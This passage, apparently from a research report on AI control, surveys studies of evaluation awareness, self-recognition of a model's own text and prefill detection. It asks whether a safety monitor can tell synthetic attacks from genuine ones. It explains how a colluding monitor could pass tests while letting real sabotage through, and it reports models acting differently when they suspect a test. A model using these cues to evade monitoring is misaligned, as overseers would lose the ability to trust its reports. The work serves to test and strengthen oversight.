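One possible remedy is to delete the last reply in a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one, as Williams and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI do. *EvalDetectBench* tested this by replacing up to nine of the final messages. The original model accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance, with no steady decline as the judges replaced more messages, probably because the earlier turns still contain that model's writing and the user's reactions to it.

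This result is partly encouraging for testers who edit an attack into a transcript of real work, because a judge's overall impression seems to depend heavily on the text the testers leave unchanged. But a monitor could also compare the edited step with the steps around it, which these judges had no reason to do.

The researchers recommend taking real transcripts from the judge's own model family. Where there are too few, they propose a statistical correction:

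1. Group the real transcripts by the family that wrote them and by type, chat or agent.
2. Express each score as its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's spread.
3. Convert that back to a score, using the average and spread for the judge's own family.
4. Mix the result with the original score, at a weight of 10%.

Suppose a Gemini transcript scores 0.60, the average for its group, and the average for the judge's own family is 0.50. The third step changes 0.60 to 0.50, and the mixture is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59.

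This small shift raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought the results closer to those from same-family transcripts alone. Part of the gain may come from the coarse scoring. A judge that answers five questions can give only six different scores, so many pairs tie, and lowering the real transcripts' scores even slightly turns ties into correct answers.

### Which cues models use

Models differ in which details they treat as evidence of a test. One benchmark task required a financial spreadsheet and included a note that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the grading note as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 called the task practical, reasoning that real work also has review criteria.

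Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied how the cues change with size. They asked six small models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain why. A larger model sorted the explanations into four kinds that Needham and colleagues had described:

- **Task formatting** covers signs such as multiple-choice options and stiff, impersonal questions.
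- **Synthetic inputs** are details that look invented, such as a mock website or oversimplified variable names.
- **Memorisation** means that the model recognises a known benchmark.
- **Meta-reasoning** means that it works out from the context what somebody might be testing.

Models below 5 billion parameters gave formatting and synthetic inputs as over 90% of their reasons. In the larger models, that share fell to about 60%, while memorisation and meta-reasoning rose to about 35%. The change began at around 8 billion parameters.

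A model's explanation may not describe what drove its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each piece of text contributed to the classification in Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium. The most influential 5% of the text accounted for about 70% of the signal in Mini and about 45% in Medium. Rewriting the telltale passages changed the classification for 59.5% of prompts in Mini and 48% in Medium.

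These are very small models by current standards, so the trend may not continue linearly. If it does, testers can't expect to fool a capable monitor just by cleaning up the format, because more of the evidence will come from whether the situation makes sense. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave, and similarly found that awareness of being evaluated depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked.

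### Looking for recognition inside the model

A model can deliberately give wrong answers to questions about tests, so some researchers read its internal activations instead, usually with a linear probe. To build one, they write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a real user or an evaluator. They record the activations for both prompts, subtract one from the other, and average the differences across pairs to get a direction in the model's internal space. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along this direction.

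An early example is *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which *EvalDetectBench* credits with recovering the distinction from Llama-3.3-70B. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues extended the method to 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the signal follows a power law in model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, reports that the depth of the signal also varied with size across 11 models, so a probe position that works in a small model may be wrong for a large one.

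Heidari and colleagues found a moderate signal in all six open-weight models they probed, but only in some layers. In the Olmo models, several layers scored below chance. They also compared the Olmo models at different training stages and found that the distinction exists before any instruction training, becomes sharper when the model learns from example conversations, and then stays much the same.

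Probes share a weakness with the transcript benchmarks. Heidari and colleagues tested their probe on honesty-test questions and real chats, which also differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on these differences, because they built it from paired prompts that match in all three. They also cite Devbunova (2026), who warns that a probe can respond to prompt format instead of awareness.

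Probes face a harder task when they must identify the individual occasions on which a model recognises a test without saying so. Researchers normally can't check the results, because they don't know what the model recognised. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gets round this by training a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it believes it is being evaluated. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on more than 160,000 invented documents about a family of models that behave this way. Further training stopped the model from discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning.

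When the system prompt named it as one of those models, it put the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and in 14.8% of its answers to real chats. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5.0%, but it rose to 94.3% when the prompt also said that the conversation was an evaluation. The researchers then tried ten linear probes and two other families of methods for reading activations, but none reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

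That is a poor result for the methods, but the trained model may have recognised some tests without leaving its sign. Before the training, the same model voiced a suspicion of being evaluated in 14.0% of its HarmBench answers, nearly three times as often as the trained version left the sign.

### Why spoken suspicion understates recognition

Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives only a lower bound on its awareness, and the count can mislead when comparing models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, but the rate at which the models identified an evaluation when asked after the interaction rose from 12.5%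 to 45.5%.

Asking directly gives something nearer to an upper bound, but only a rough one. Better questions raised some judges' AUROC by 0.08 in *EvalDetectBench*, so any one set of questions may understate what the model can do. A correct answer afterwards also doesn't prove that the model had recognised the test at the time. For a monitor, the true figure probably lies between the two measurements, which are more than 40 points apart for Opus 4.6.

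Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show that a model can behave differently in a test even when its reasoning never mentions one. They used models trained to add type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in evaluations than in deployment. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until their detector found no mention of an evaluation. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation-like contexts, and another 65.3 points more often. Because these models were trained to do this, the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

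### Does recognition change what a model does?

Aranguri and Bloom (2026) argue in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* that models look safer than they are when they say they may be being evaluated. According to a summary of the result in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026), the open-weight models mentioned a possible evaluation in roughly 3 to 6% of their responses across about 19 benchmarks. They refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses than in the rest.

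Even at the top of both ranges, where 6% of responses mention a test and those responses have a refusal rate 18 points higher, a benchmark's overall refusal rate rises by only about 1.1 points. If the models also recognized tests without saying so, the effect could be larger, but Aranguri and Bloom's comparison would not show it.

Bharadwaj and Kirk point out that the comparison is also confounded, because a blatantly harmful request is more likely both to look like a test and to be refused. They therefore compared responses that mentioned evaluation with responses to the same prompt that didn't, at several points in the training of an Olmo 3.1 model. The difference in refusals shrank to what they call "modest but positive", and it varied widely between training stages.

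Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. In the experiment mentioned earlier, they inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and saw small effects at most. Changing the reasoning directly gives better evidence about cause and effect than comparing responses that happened to differ.

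The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. Aranguri and Bloom's figures imply only a small shift in scores, partly due to the choice of prompts. Knecht and colleagues tested whether it matters that a model writes that it is being evaluated, which is a narrower question than whether it matters that the model recognises the evaluation. In Montoya and colleagues' models, removing every such statement left the behaviour in place, so a model could pass Knecht and colleagues' test and still treat evaluations differently.

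Another approach changes what the model is told about its situation, without directly altering its reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, and varied the note placed before each request. A note saying that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals by an average of 13.8 percentage points compared with no note. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points.

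Garg and colleagues compared two further notes to check that the models weren't simply reacting to being watched. Both said that responses would be logged, one for product improvement and the other for review by an AI safety team. The refusal rate was 4.6 points higher with the second note. A model might still treat such a note as an instruction to be careful, and none of these models had to detect the test unaided.

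Telling a model that it is being evaluated can make it refuse more or less often, depending on the model. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a system prompt announcing that safety researchers would review the response made Qwen3-235B refuse harmful requests 22 percentage points more often and Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 points less often. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on these prompts. A model may refuse less often because it concludes that answering a tester's request is harmless.

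Experiments that alter activations also give mixed results on whether test awareness makes models behave better or worse. *Do LLMs comply differently during tests* describes an experiment that pushed the reasoning model QwQ towards awareness of a test. Its compliance with harmful tasks presented as real rose from 36.2% to 56.3%. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites the reverse pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned evaluations less and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. Altering activations may change other things too, so neither experiment completely isolates the effect of awareness.

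The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much an effect of this size could distort a test of a monitor. Suppose a monitor classifies synthetic attacks as tests 60 percentage points more often than genuine ones, and that this classification raises its reporting rate by 13.8 points, the same increase the explicit note produced in refusals. Its catch rate would then be 0.6 × 13.8, or about 8 points, higher on synthetic attacks than on genuine ones. This is only an illustration, because refusing a request and reporting another model's attack are different behaviours. It suggests that the tendencies seen in current models would moderately distort a catch rate but not reverse its meaning, as deliberate collusion would.

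### More recent models

The newest judges in *EvalDetectBench* date from March 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. There is less evidence on these models, partly because some show little of their reasoning. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, includes Claude Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In hazardous-task episodes with visible reasoning, the models appeared to suspect an evaluation 19% of the time when they answered once, and 6% of the time when they controlled the robot step by step.

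Most of these suspicions came from DeepSeek's model. Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries of its reasoning, which showed no sign of suspicion. The GPT models returned reasoning too rarely to support a conclusion. Counting stated suspicions is therefore least informative for some of the models that developers would prefer to use as monitors.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. The researchers nevertheless concluded that awareness did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so. A monitor that recognises a synthetic attack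 can more easily infer what its testers want, because they always want it to report the attack.

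## Does the writing itself show who produced it?

Unlike other monitors, one that runs on the same model as the agent can use how closely a step in the transcript resembles its own writing as a cue to who wrote it. A genuine attack by the agent is on-policy, meaning that the model produced the text itself in the current setting. A synthetic attack is off-policy, because a person or another model wrote it, or because the same model wrote it under a tester's instructions. A colluding monitor that could detect the difference could report harm that reads like someone else's work and let through harm that reads like its own.

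Editing an attack into real work doesn't remove the cue of writing style, because somebody still has to write the harmful step. A model's style also needs no planning, unlike a mark that an agent leaves on purpose, so every genuine attack might have it.

### Early tests of self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models can recognize their own text. They collected news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people, then showed a model two summaries of the same article and asked which one it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the rest with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models.

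The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles, and both became more than 90% accurate. So the summaries must have contained enough information to identify their writer, though the models made little use of it before this training.

Later studies disagree about how well untrained models recognize their own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes two of them. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because models picked the answer they considered best, while Laine and colleagues found that some models did clearly better than chance. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on text by all ten. Always denying authorship would have been right 90% of the time, but most models scored below that. When they had to name which of the ten had written a text, they did about as well as guessing.

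These negative results are weaker than they look, because a model's answer depends on how readily it says yes as well as on how well it recognises its own text. When GPT-4 judged one summary at a time, it hardly ever said the summary was its own, even when it was. Most models in *Know Thyself?* also rarely answered yes.

### Text inserted into a model's own turn

Some interfaces let a developer write the start of a model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and have the model continue as if the text were its own. This is called prefilling. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models have prefill awareness, the ability to tell prefilled text from text they wrote.

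If the researchers had inserted a plan to seize power and the model had refused to go on, it would have been unclear whether the model had recognised the tampering or merely objected to the plan. They therefore used trivial choices, such as tea or coffee. GPT-5 generated 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They put each question to the tested model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, that left 652 questions.

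They then inserted text that argued for one of the options, in three ways:

- **Reasoning:** the start of a chain of thought that leans towards the option and breaks off mid-sentence.
- **Opening of the answer:** roughly the first 25 words of a reply that commits to the option.
- **Earlier turn:** a complete reply that chooses the option, after which the user asks for a final answer.

After the model responded, the researchers asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from somewhere else. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

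The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted texts that the model identified as not its own and the share of untouched texts that it identified as its own. Guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on reasoning that argued against its usual choice. It never labeled its own text as inserted, so this score means it detected a little over a third of the insertions. TV between the inserted and untouched text was therefore at least 0.35.

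This is a cautious estimate. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on altered reasoning rose to 96%, and with the strongest prompting tested, it detected 95% of these insertions. Its accuracy fell when the question didn't mention tampering. Under the standard question, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models tested hardly ever identified an insertion as not their own.

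The researchers also measured resistance, meaning whether the model returned to its usual choice despite the inserted text. Across models, resistance was almost unrelated to detection, with a correlation of 0.08, and depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's preference. A model that resists inserted text may therefore disagree with it without having detected the insertion.

### Style and imitation

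In the standard version of this experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text in a separate conversation, where the researchers asked it to argue for a given option. The text was still off-policy, because the model would have written something different if it had been answering the question. Testers therefore can't make a synthetic attack on-policy just by having the agent's own model write it.

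Claude models detected insertions more easily when a different model had worded them. Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the insertions without changing their arguments or length. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that catches a third of insertions would catch about 70% if its odds of detection were multiplied by 4.7. Gemini 3 Flash was no better at detecting the rephrased insertions than the originals.

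Imitating the tested model's style had the opposite effect. The researchers gave the model five of its own ordinary answers and had it write the insertions in the same style. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 then denied having written text that argued against its usual choice.

| Inserted text | Standard version | After imitating five of its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% |
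| Opening of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 0% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, detection of altered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. That is a large drop for an easy change, but the figures come from the standard question, which understates what Opus 4.5 can detect. They also don't show whether a model that reasons first, or a trained classifier, would still find a difference.

The researchers also had insertions rewritten in absurd styles, such as pirate talk. Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of the pirate insertions, while DeepSeek V3 disowned none. DeepSeek V3 can presumably tell pirate talk from its usual prose, so it probably answers "me" out of habit. If a monitor doesn't disown a text, that is poor evidence that it noticed nothing.

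### Accidental cues

Some of the cues in these experiments have little to do with style. The researchers had another model sort the reasons Opus 4.5 gave for disowning text. For inserted openings, 77% of its explanations mentioned a mismatch in voice. For inserted reasoning, 97% mentioned an odd structure, chiefly a visible tag that marks the text as thinking. Opus 4.5 rarely produces such a tag in reply to a casual question. The researchers added it because the interface didn't let them write into the model's hidden reasoning, so they had to imitate that reasoning in the visible reply.

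This workaround may therefore explain much of the high detection rate for altered reasoning. How much is unclear, because the paper's examples of unaltered answers in this condition also contain such a tag, and a model's stated reason may not be the real reason for its answer.

Wang and colleagues had a subtler accident when they moved on to longer transcripts. They had six models do coding tasks, act as agents in harmless scenarios, and chat. Then they showed models the saved transcripts and asked who had written them. The testing software, Inspect, had attached a tag with a message identifier to text by GPT-5.2. Inspect's viewer didn't show the tag, but the models received it with the text. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

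Success also misled Gemini and GPT-5.2, which were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had solved the problem. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug, and replied that it remembered the whole thinking process. This bias can look like self-recognition if a model's own sessions succeed more often than the others.

Results on these transcripts also varied widely with the material and the wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80% balanced accuracy on coding sessions with one wording and 52% with another, and it stayed close to chance on chats. GPT-5.2 scored 74% on chats with the first wording but 41% on coding sessions. If models could reliably recognize their own writing, the results would probably be steadier.

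Testers can look for accidents by reading the raw text that the monitor receives, instead of a tidy display of it, and remove any they find. But a difference in style runs through the whole inserted step, so they have to rewrite the step to remove it.

### Why 88% is hard to interpret

One experiment in the study used material much like synthetic attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 500 invented transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights out of the company or sabotaging research, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked them for realism over several rounds of revision. Wang and colleagues cut each transcript off near the end, presented the earlier steps to the tested model as its own, and let it continue. They then asked it who had produced the earlier steps. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

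The 88% rate alone doesn't show that Opus 4.5 can recognize its own writing, because the false-positive rate is unknown. Measuring it would require transcripts in which Opus 4.5 really had done something seriously wrong, and the researchers note that these are difficult to obtain. If Opus 4.5 disowned none of its own misdeeds, its balanced accuracy would be 94%. If it disowned 88% of them too, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, and its answer would give no information about who wrote the text.

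The second possibility is plausible. A model trained to be harmless may label any harmful act as not its own because the act is out of character. In the coding comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled nearly every session as not its own, including most of the successful sessions it had produced.

However, harmful content doesn't reliably make a model suspect an insertion. The researchers repeated the insertion experiment with questions about ethics and power-seeking. When its reasoning was altered, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual position in 87% of cases, compared with 49% for trivial questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting those insertions fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it called the question leading or treated the inserted text as its own mistake.

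The same gap in the evidence affects tests of monitors. The error in a catch rate depends on *s* − *g*, where *s* is how often a monitor judges synthetic attacks to be tests and *g* is how often it judges genuine attacks to be tests. The 88% at best measures something like *s*, and *g* remains unknown without genuine attacks.

### One replaced reply in somebody else's conversation

A separate monitor usually reads the agent's work as a transcript from outside, not as its own earlier turns. If testers have edited an attack into that transcript, one step has a different writer from the steps around it. The last experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to this situation.

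They took 198 conversations from two public collections and made 14 versions of each, 2,772 items in all. Some versions kept every original reply. In the others, they replaced one of the assistant's replies with a different text, usually a reply that another model had written for that point. The tested model saw the whole conversation, with one reply singled out, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely that reply was to have come from a different source than the others.

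Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models, with an AUROC of 0.80. According to the earlier table, when a detector is this good, a 95% catch rate can guarantee at most 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.76 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. Three older GPT models scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to find the original replies more suspicious.

This experiment measures how well a model notices that one reply doesn't fit with the rest. It doesn't measure self-recognition, because the tested model hadn't written the original replies either. Any capable monitor could notice the mismatch, whether or not it shares a model with the agent. It hardly mattered which model had written the replacement. Telling one model to write in another's style didn't make the replacement harder to detect, and several of the tested models found it slightly more suspicious. Imitation from real examples did succeed. The difference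 may be that a model told to adopt a style tends to caricature it.

The AUROC may overstate how easy it is to detect a well-made synthetic attack. In one published item, the assistant's replies are short and casual until GPT-4o-mini's replacement, a formal list of resources. Testers who edit a current agent's transcript would start from text much closer to what a current model writes.

Models rarely mentioned a replaced reply unless asked. When all 14 models simply continued the conversations, less than 1% of any model's responses mentioned tampering. In an extreme case, a passage about the software LangChain interrupted a conversation about a painful family matter. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of an insertion at 100 out of 100 when asked directly, but when asked to continue the conversation, it ignored the passage and carried on with the family matter.

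### Why a model's own text is more predictable to it

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs of self-recognition that don't depend on a model's statements. They measured how uncertain a model is while it reads.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The entropy of these probabilities is

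*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is 0. If two tokens are equally likely, it is 0.69 nats, and if ten are, it is 2.3 nats. Entropy depends only on the model's predictions, so researchers can measure it on any text, whoever wrote it.

Five models answered the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all the answers, and its entropy was averaged over the tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Blander writing by one model can't explain this, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. Models also had lower entropy on their own text when the text was in the user's part of the conversation, where a monitor would normally read a transcript.

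Part of the explanation is how a model reacts to surprise. The surprise of a token, *S*, is −log *p* for the token that actually comes next, so an unlikely token has a high surprise. When a model writes, it draws each token from its own probabilities, and the average surprise then equals the entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying surprise to a fixed text and measured the entropy at the next position. The relative change was roughly

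Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + β.

The first term means that entropy rises after a token more surprising than the model expected and falls after a less surprising one. The slope *a* was similar in all the conditions tested. The constant β was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

When a model processes its own answer, the tokens are on average no more surprising than it predicted, so its entropy keeps falling. Another model's answer usually contains tokens to which it assigns a lower probability, and each one raises its entropy again. To test whether surprise was a cause, the researchers altered the internal activations that represent it, and the entropy moved in the predicted direction. They regard this as only part of the mechanism.

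The gap was larger in larger models. At around 2 billion parameters, models were about as uncertain on their own text as on other models' text. At around 70 billion, their entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the gap was essentially absent before any instruction training. It first appeared after training on example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After training on people's preferences between answers, it appeared in the user's turn as well.

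A difference of a few tenths of a nat is small compared with the variation from token to token, so a short edit would reveal little, but the difference is easier to detect over a long passage. Suppose the entropy of single tokens has a standard deviation of 1 nat and tokens are independent. The average over 400 tokens then has a standard error of 0.05 nats, so a gap of 0.2 nats would be four standard errors. Real tokens aren't independent, and entropy also depends on the subject, so a monitor would need more text than this. But testers who add one command leave far less evidence than testers who write pages of reasoning.

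A monitor's instructions also differ from the agent's, which could weaken the signal. The researchers tested something similar by giving Llama-3.1-70B different personas, such as a pirate or a scientist. Its entropy was lowest when it read text it had written under the same persona.

There is no evidence yet that this signal affects what a monitor reports. The experiments used simple prompts and models much less capable than frontier models, and they didn't include agent transcripts, in which a model's writing alternates with files and tool results.

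The signal also seems to be separate from what a model can report about its text. In another experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B an open request, such as to think of a food, and inserted an opening about haggis into its response. The model could often report the insertion. The researchers then replaced its stored activations for the request with those from a request to describe haggis. For four of five topics, the probability that the model reported an insertion fell below 1%. It had apparently compared the text with a plan it formed when it read the request. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests the same explanation for self-recognition.

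Changing only the part of the activations that represents surprise and entropy did not change the model's report of whether it had written the text. A model could therefore deny having written a text while still predicting it as it would a familiar one.

### Leniency without collusion

A monitor may treat its own model's writing differently without any intention to deceive. Khullar and colleagues found that models were more lenient when a conversation presented an action as their own, which they call self-attribution bias. The bias depended on which model wrote the text as well as on the layout. The layouts that lowered the AUROC on a model's own patches left it at 0.99 on patches by another model. Across pairs of models, the bias was strongest when the same model had written the patch and rated it.

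The bias also raised ratings of incorrect patches, which a monitor most needs to catch, more than ratings of correct ones. In one setting, planted comments had led a model to write insecure code, and the bias made the model five times as likely to approve it. For example, a monitor that would otherwise approve 4% of such patches would approve 20%. Giving one of the models more room to reason did not consistently help.

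Synthetic attacks could easily miss this, because they are off-policy text, and the bias was weak or absent on such text in the coding experiments. But in a set of computer-use scenarios that the tested models hadn't written, ratings still shifted when the layout presented the actions as the model's own.

A separate monitor that reads the transcript in a new conversation avoids the effect of the layout, but it may still be somewhat lenient towards familiar text. Panickssery and colleagues showed models summaries in new conversations and found that each model favoured its own. This preference grew or shrank as they trained models to recognise their own text better or worse.

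Wataoka and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Asvin G. and Lindsey, explain models' preference for their own text by predictability. Models rate text higher when they find it less surprising, whoever wrote it. If the same holds for judgements of harm, which these studies didn't test in a separate monitor, an honest monitor would be slightly more lenient towards a genuine attack by its own model than towards a synthetic one. The developer would see the same gap in catch rates as from mild collusion.

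## Does the choice of task and misdeed give a test away?

Even if testers imitated an agent's style perfectly, their choice of attacks could still give the tests away. They decide what harm each synthetic attack does, how hard it is to spot and which transcript it goes into. If an agent would decide differently, each attack may look real by itself while the set as a whole has a different distribution from genuine attacks.

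### How a set of realistic attacks can be wrong

The set of tests may leave out a kind of attack that agents attempt, such as deliberately doing poor work on a research project. It may also include attacks in the wrong proportions, for example if half the tests are leaks but agents rarely leak anything.

Synthetic attacks are also likely to be easier to recognize as harmful than genuine ones. Testers need to be sure that their attacks are harmful, so they tend to write attacks whose harm an expert could identify, while an agent that wants to avoid being caught has a reason to leave room for an innocent explanation. Testers might also spread attacks evenly over the weeks, while an agent might wait until it has access to something worth attacking. Testers who edit attacks into randomly chosen transcripts will put some in settings where sabotage achieves nothing, such as a student's homework.

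A monitor can use such a mismatch without remembering earlier tests. If it expects testers to stage leaks often and agents to leak almost never, a single leak is evidence of a test. It could have learned these expectations in training, since published safety research describes many test scenarios.

### A worked example

The shares and catch rates in this table are invented.

| Type of attack | Share of genuine attacks | Share of synthetic attacks | Difference in points | Honest monitor's catch rate |
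|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a security flaw | 10% | 40% | 30 | 99% |
| Leaking confidential data | 5% | 30% | 25 | 98% |
| Doing deliberately poor research | 50% | 20% | 30 | 92% |
| Tampering with logs | 35% | 10% | 25 | 76% |

The differences add up to 110 points, so the total variation distance is at least half that, or 0.55. It is exactly 0.55 if synthetic and genuine attacks of the same type are indistinguishable. In that case, by the earlier bound, a 95% score guarantees a catch rate of only 40% on genuine attacks.

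The honest monitor scores 95% on the synthetic mix. On the genuine mix it would catch about 87%, because agents in this example prefer the attacks it is worst at spotting.

Suppose a colluding monitor detects every attack and can use the type of attack, but nothing finer, to guess whether it is staged. To score 95% on the test, it can let through only 5% of the synthetic attacks. It lets through the most genuine attacks if it ignores only log tampering, which is 3.5 times as common among genuine attacks as among synthetic ones. Ignoring half of the log tampering lowers its test score by 5 points and lets through 17.5% of genuine attacks, so it catches 82.5% of them.

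That is far better than the guaranteed 40%. The gap would reach its full 55 points only if the monitor reported all flaws and leaks and nothing else, and its test score would then be 70%. A high score therefore limits how much a monitor can gain from wrong proportions.

A missing attack type does more damage. If the testers had never staged log tampering, which makes up 35% of genuine attacks, the monitor could let all of it through without lowering its test score.

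Testers can guard against wrong proportions by reporting the catch rate for each type separately. The colluding monitor's 50% on log tampering would then stand out. If synthetic and genuine attacks are alike within each type, the catch rate on genuine attacks can't be lower than the lowest of these rates, however often agents attempt each type. To rely on this minimum, testers need enough tests of every type and a complete list of types.

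### Separating the task from its surroundings

A model may suspect a test because of its task or because the files, tool results and user look fake. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) call these task-driven and environment-driven awareness and measure them separately.

The researchers began with real sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model summarised the task in each session, and they ran the same tasks again in a simulation using Petri, the tool in which one model stages a situation for another. They added software that imitated Claude Code's instructions and tools. Each simulated session therefore had the same kind of task as its real counterpart, but in different surroundings.

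The researchers also used the simulation for sabotage scenarios, in which a model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had an opportunity to do a safety project badly. For instance, it might have to produce training data that would make an AI model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, the data was meant to change the model being tested.

Judges then saw two transcripts in random order, wrote a short explanation and said which was more likely to come from an evaluation. On the ordinary tasks, the best judge, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Most of the judges scored below 50%, so they tended to find the simulation more realistic than the real sessions. But when the simulated transcript was a sabotage scenario, every judge tended to identify it correctly. They often cited the high stakes and sensitivity of the situation.

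The models were also less likely to bring up the possibility of a test unprompted when the research had an ordinary aim, such as better performance in mathematics, than when it concerned safety, even though the simulation was the same. The pre-release Opus 4.5 was generally more suspicious when the research would change the model itself.

Souly and colleagues think task-driven awareness may be unavoidable. Models probably don't do such high-stakes work in real use yet, so a model given such work has good reason to suspect a test.

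This result is less discouraging for a test of monitors than it looks, because the judges compared staged sabotage with ordinary work, and genuine sabotage would also stand out from ordinary work. Suspicion distorts a catch rate only to the extent that synthetic attacks arouse more suspicion than genuine ones. Souly and colleagues similarly argue that if an agent's tasks have the same distribution in tests and in real use, the agent would be about equally suspicious in both, and the test would still be representative.

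### Re-creating fifty real sessions

Ahlqvist and colleagues later tried the same separation on newer models and got a worse result. Souly and Kirk worked on both studies, so the two results don't come from competing groups.

The researchers drew 50 Claude Code sessions at random from a filtered pool that four AI safety fellows had donated. They cut each session off before the user's second message, which left one request and the agent's work on it. Petri's simulating model received only that request and had to invent the rest, including file contents and command output. The model under test then compared each re-creation with the original, once in each order, which gave 100 judgements per model.

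Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to add realism in two ways, by revising the simulator's output using feedback and by running the tested model inside real coding-agent software. Even with the better method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each recognised the simulation in more than 80% of comparisons, although the task was the same. Combining the methods gave no consistent further gain.

They also compared every re-creation with all 50 originals, not only its own. The win rates rose to between 26% and 33% for Sonnet 4.6 and between 14% and 29% for Opus 4.8, depending on the method. A judge can check two versions of the same task against each other more easily than two different tasks. A monitor never sees the untouched original beside a synthetic attack, so the comparison with all 50 originals is closer to its situation.

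The study also allows a rough estimate of how much the task matters. The researchers had run unmodified Petri on high-stakes coding scenarios, such as one where the model could copy itself elsewhere. The table shows the win rates for those scenarios and for re-created ordinary tasks, measured against all 50 originals.

| Judge | High-stakes scenarios | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 31% |
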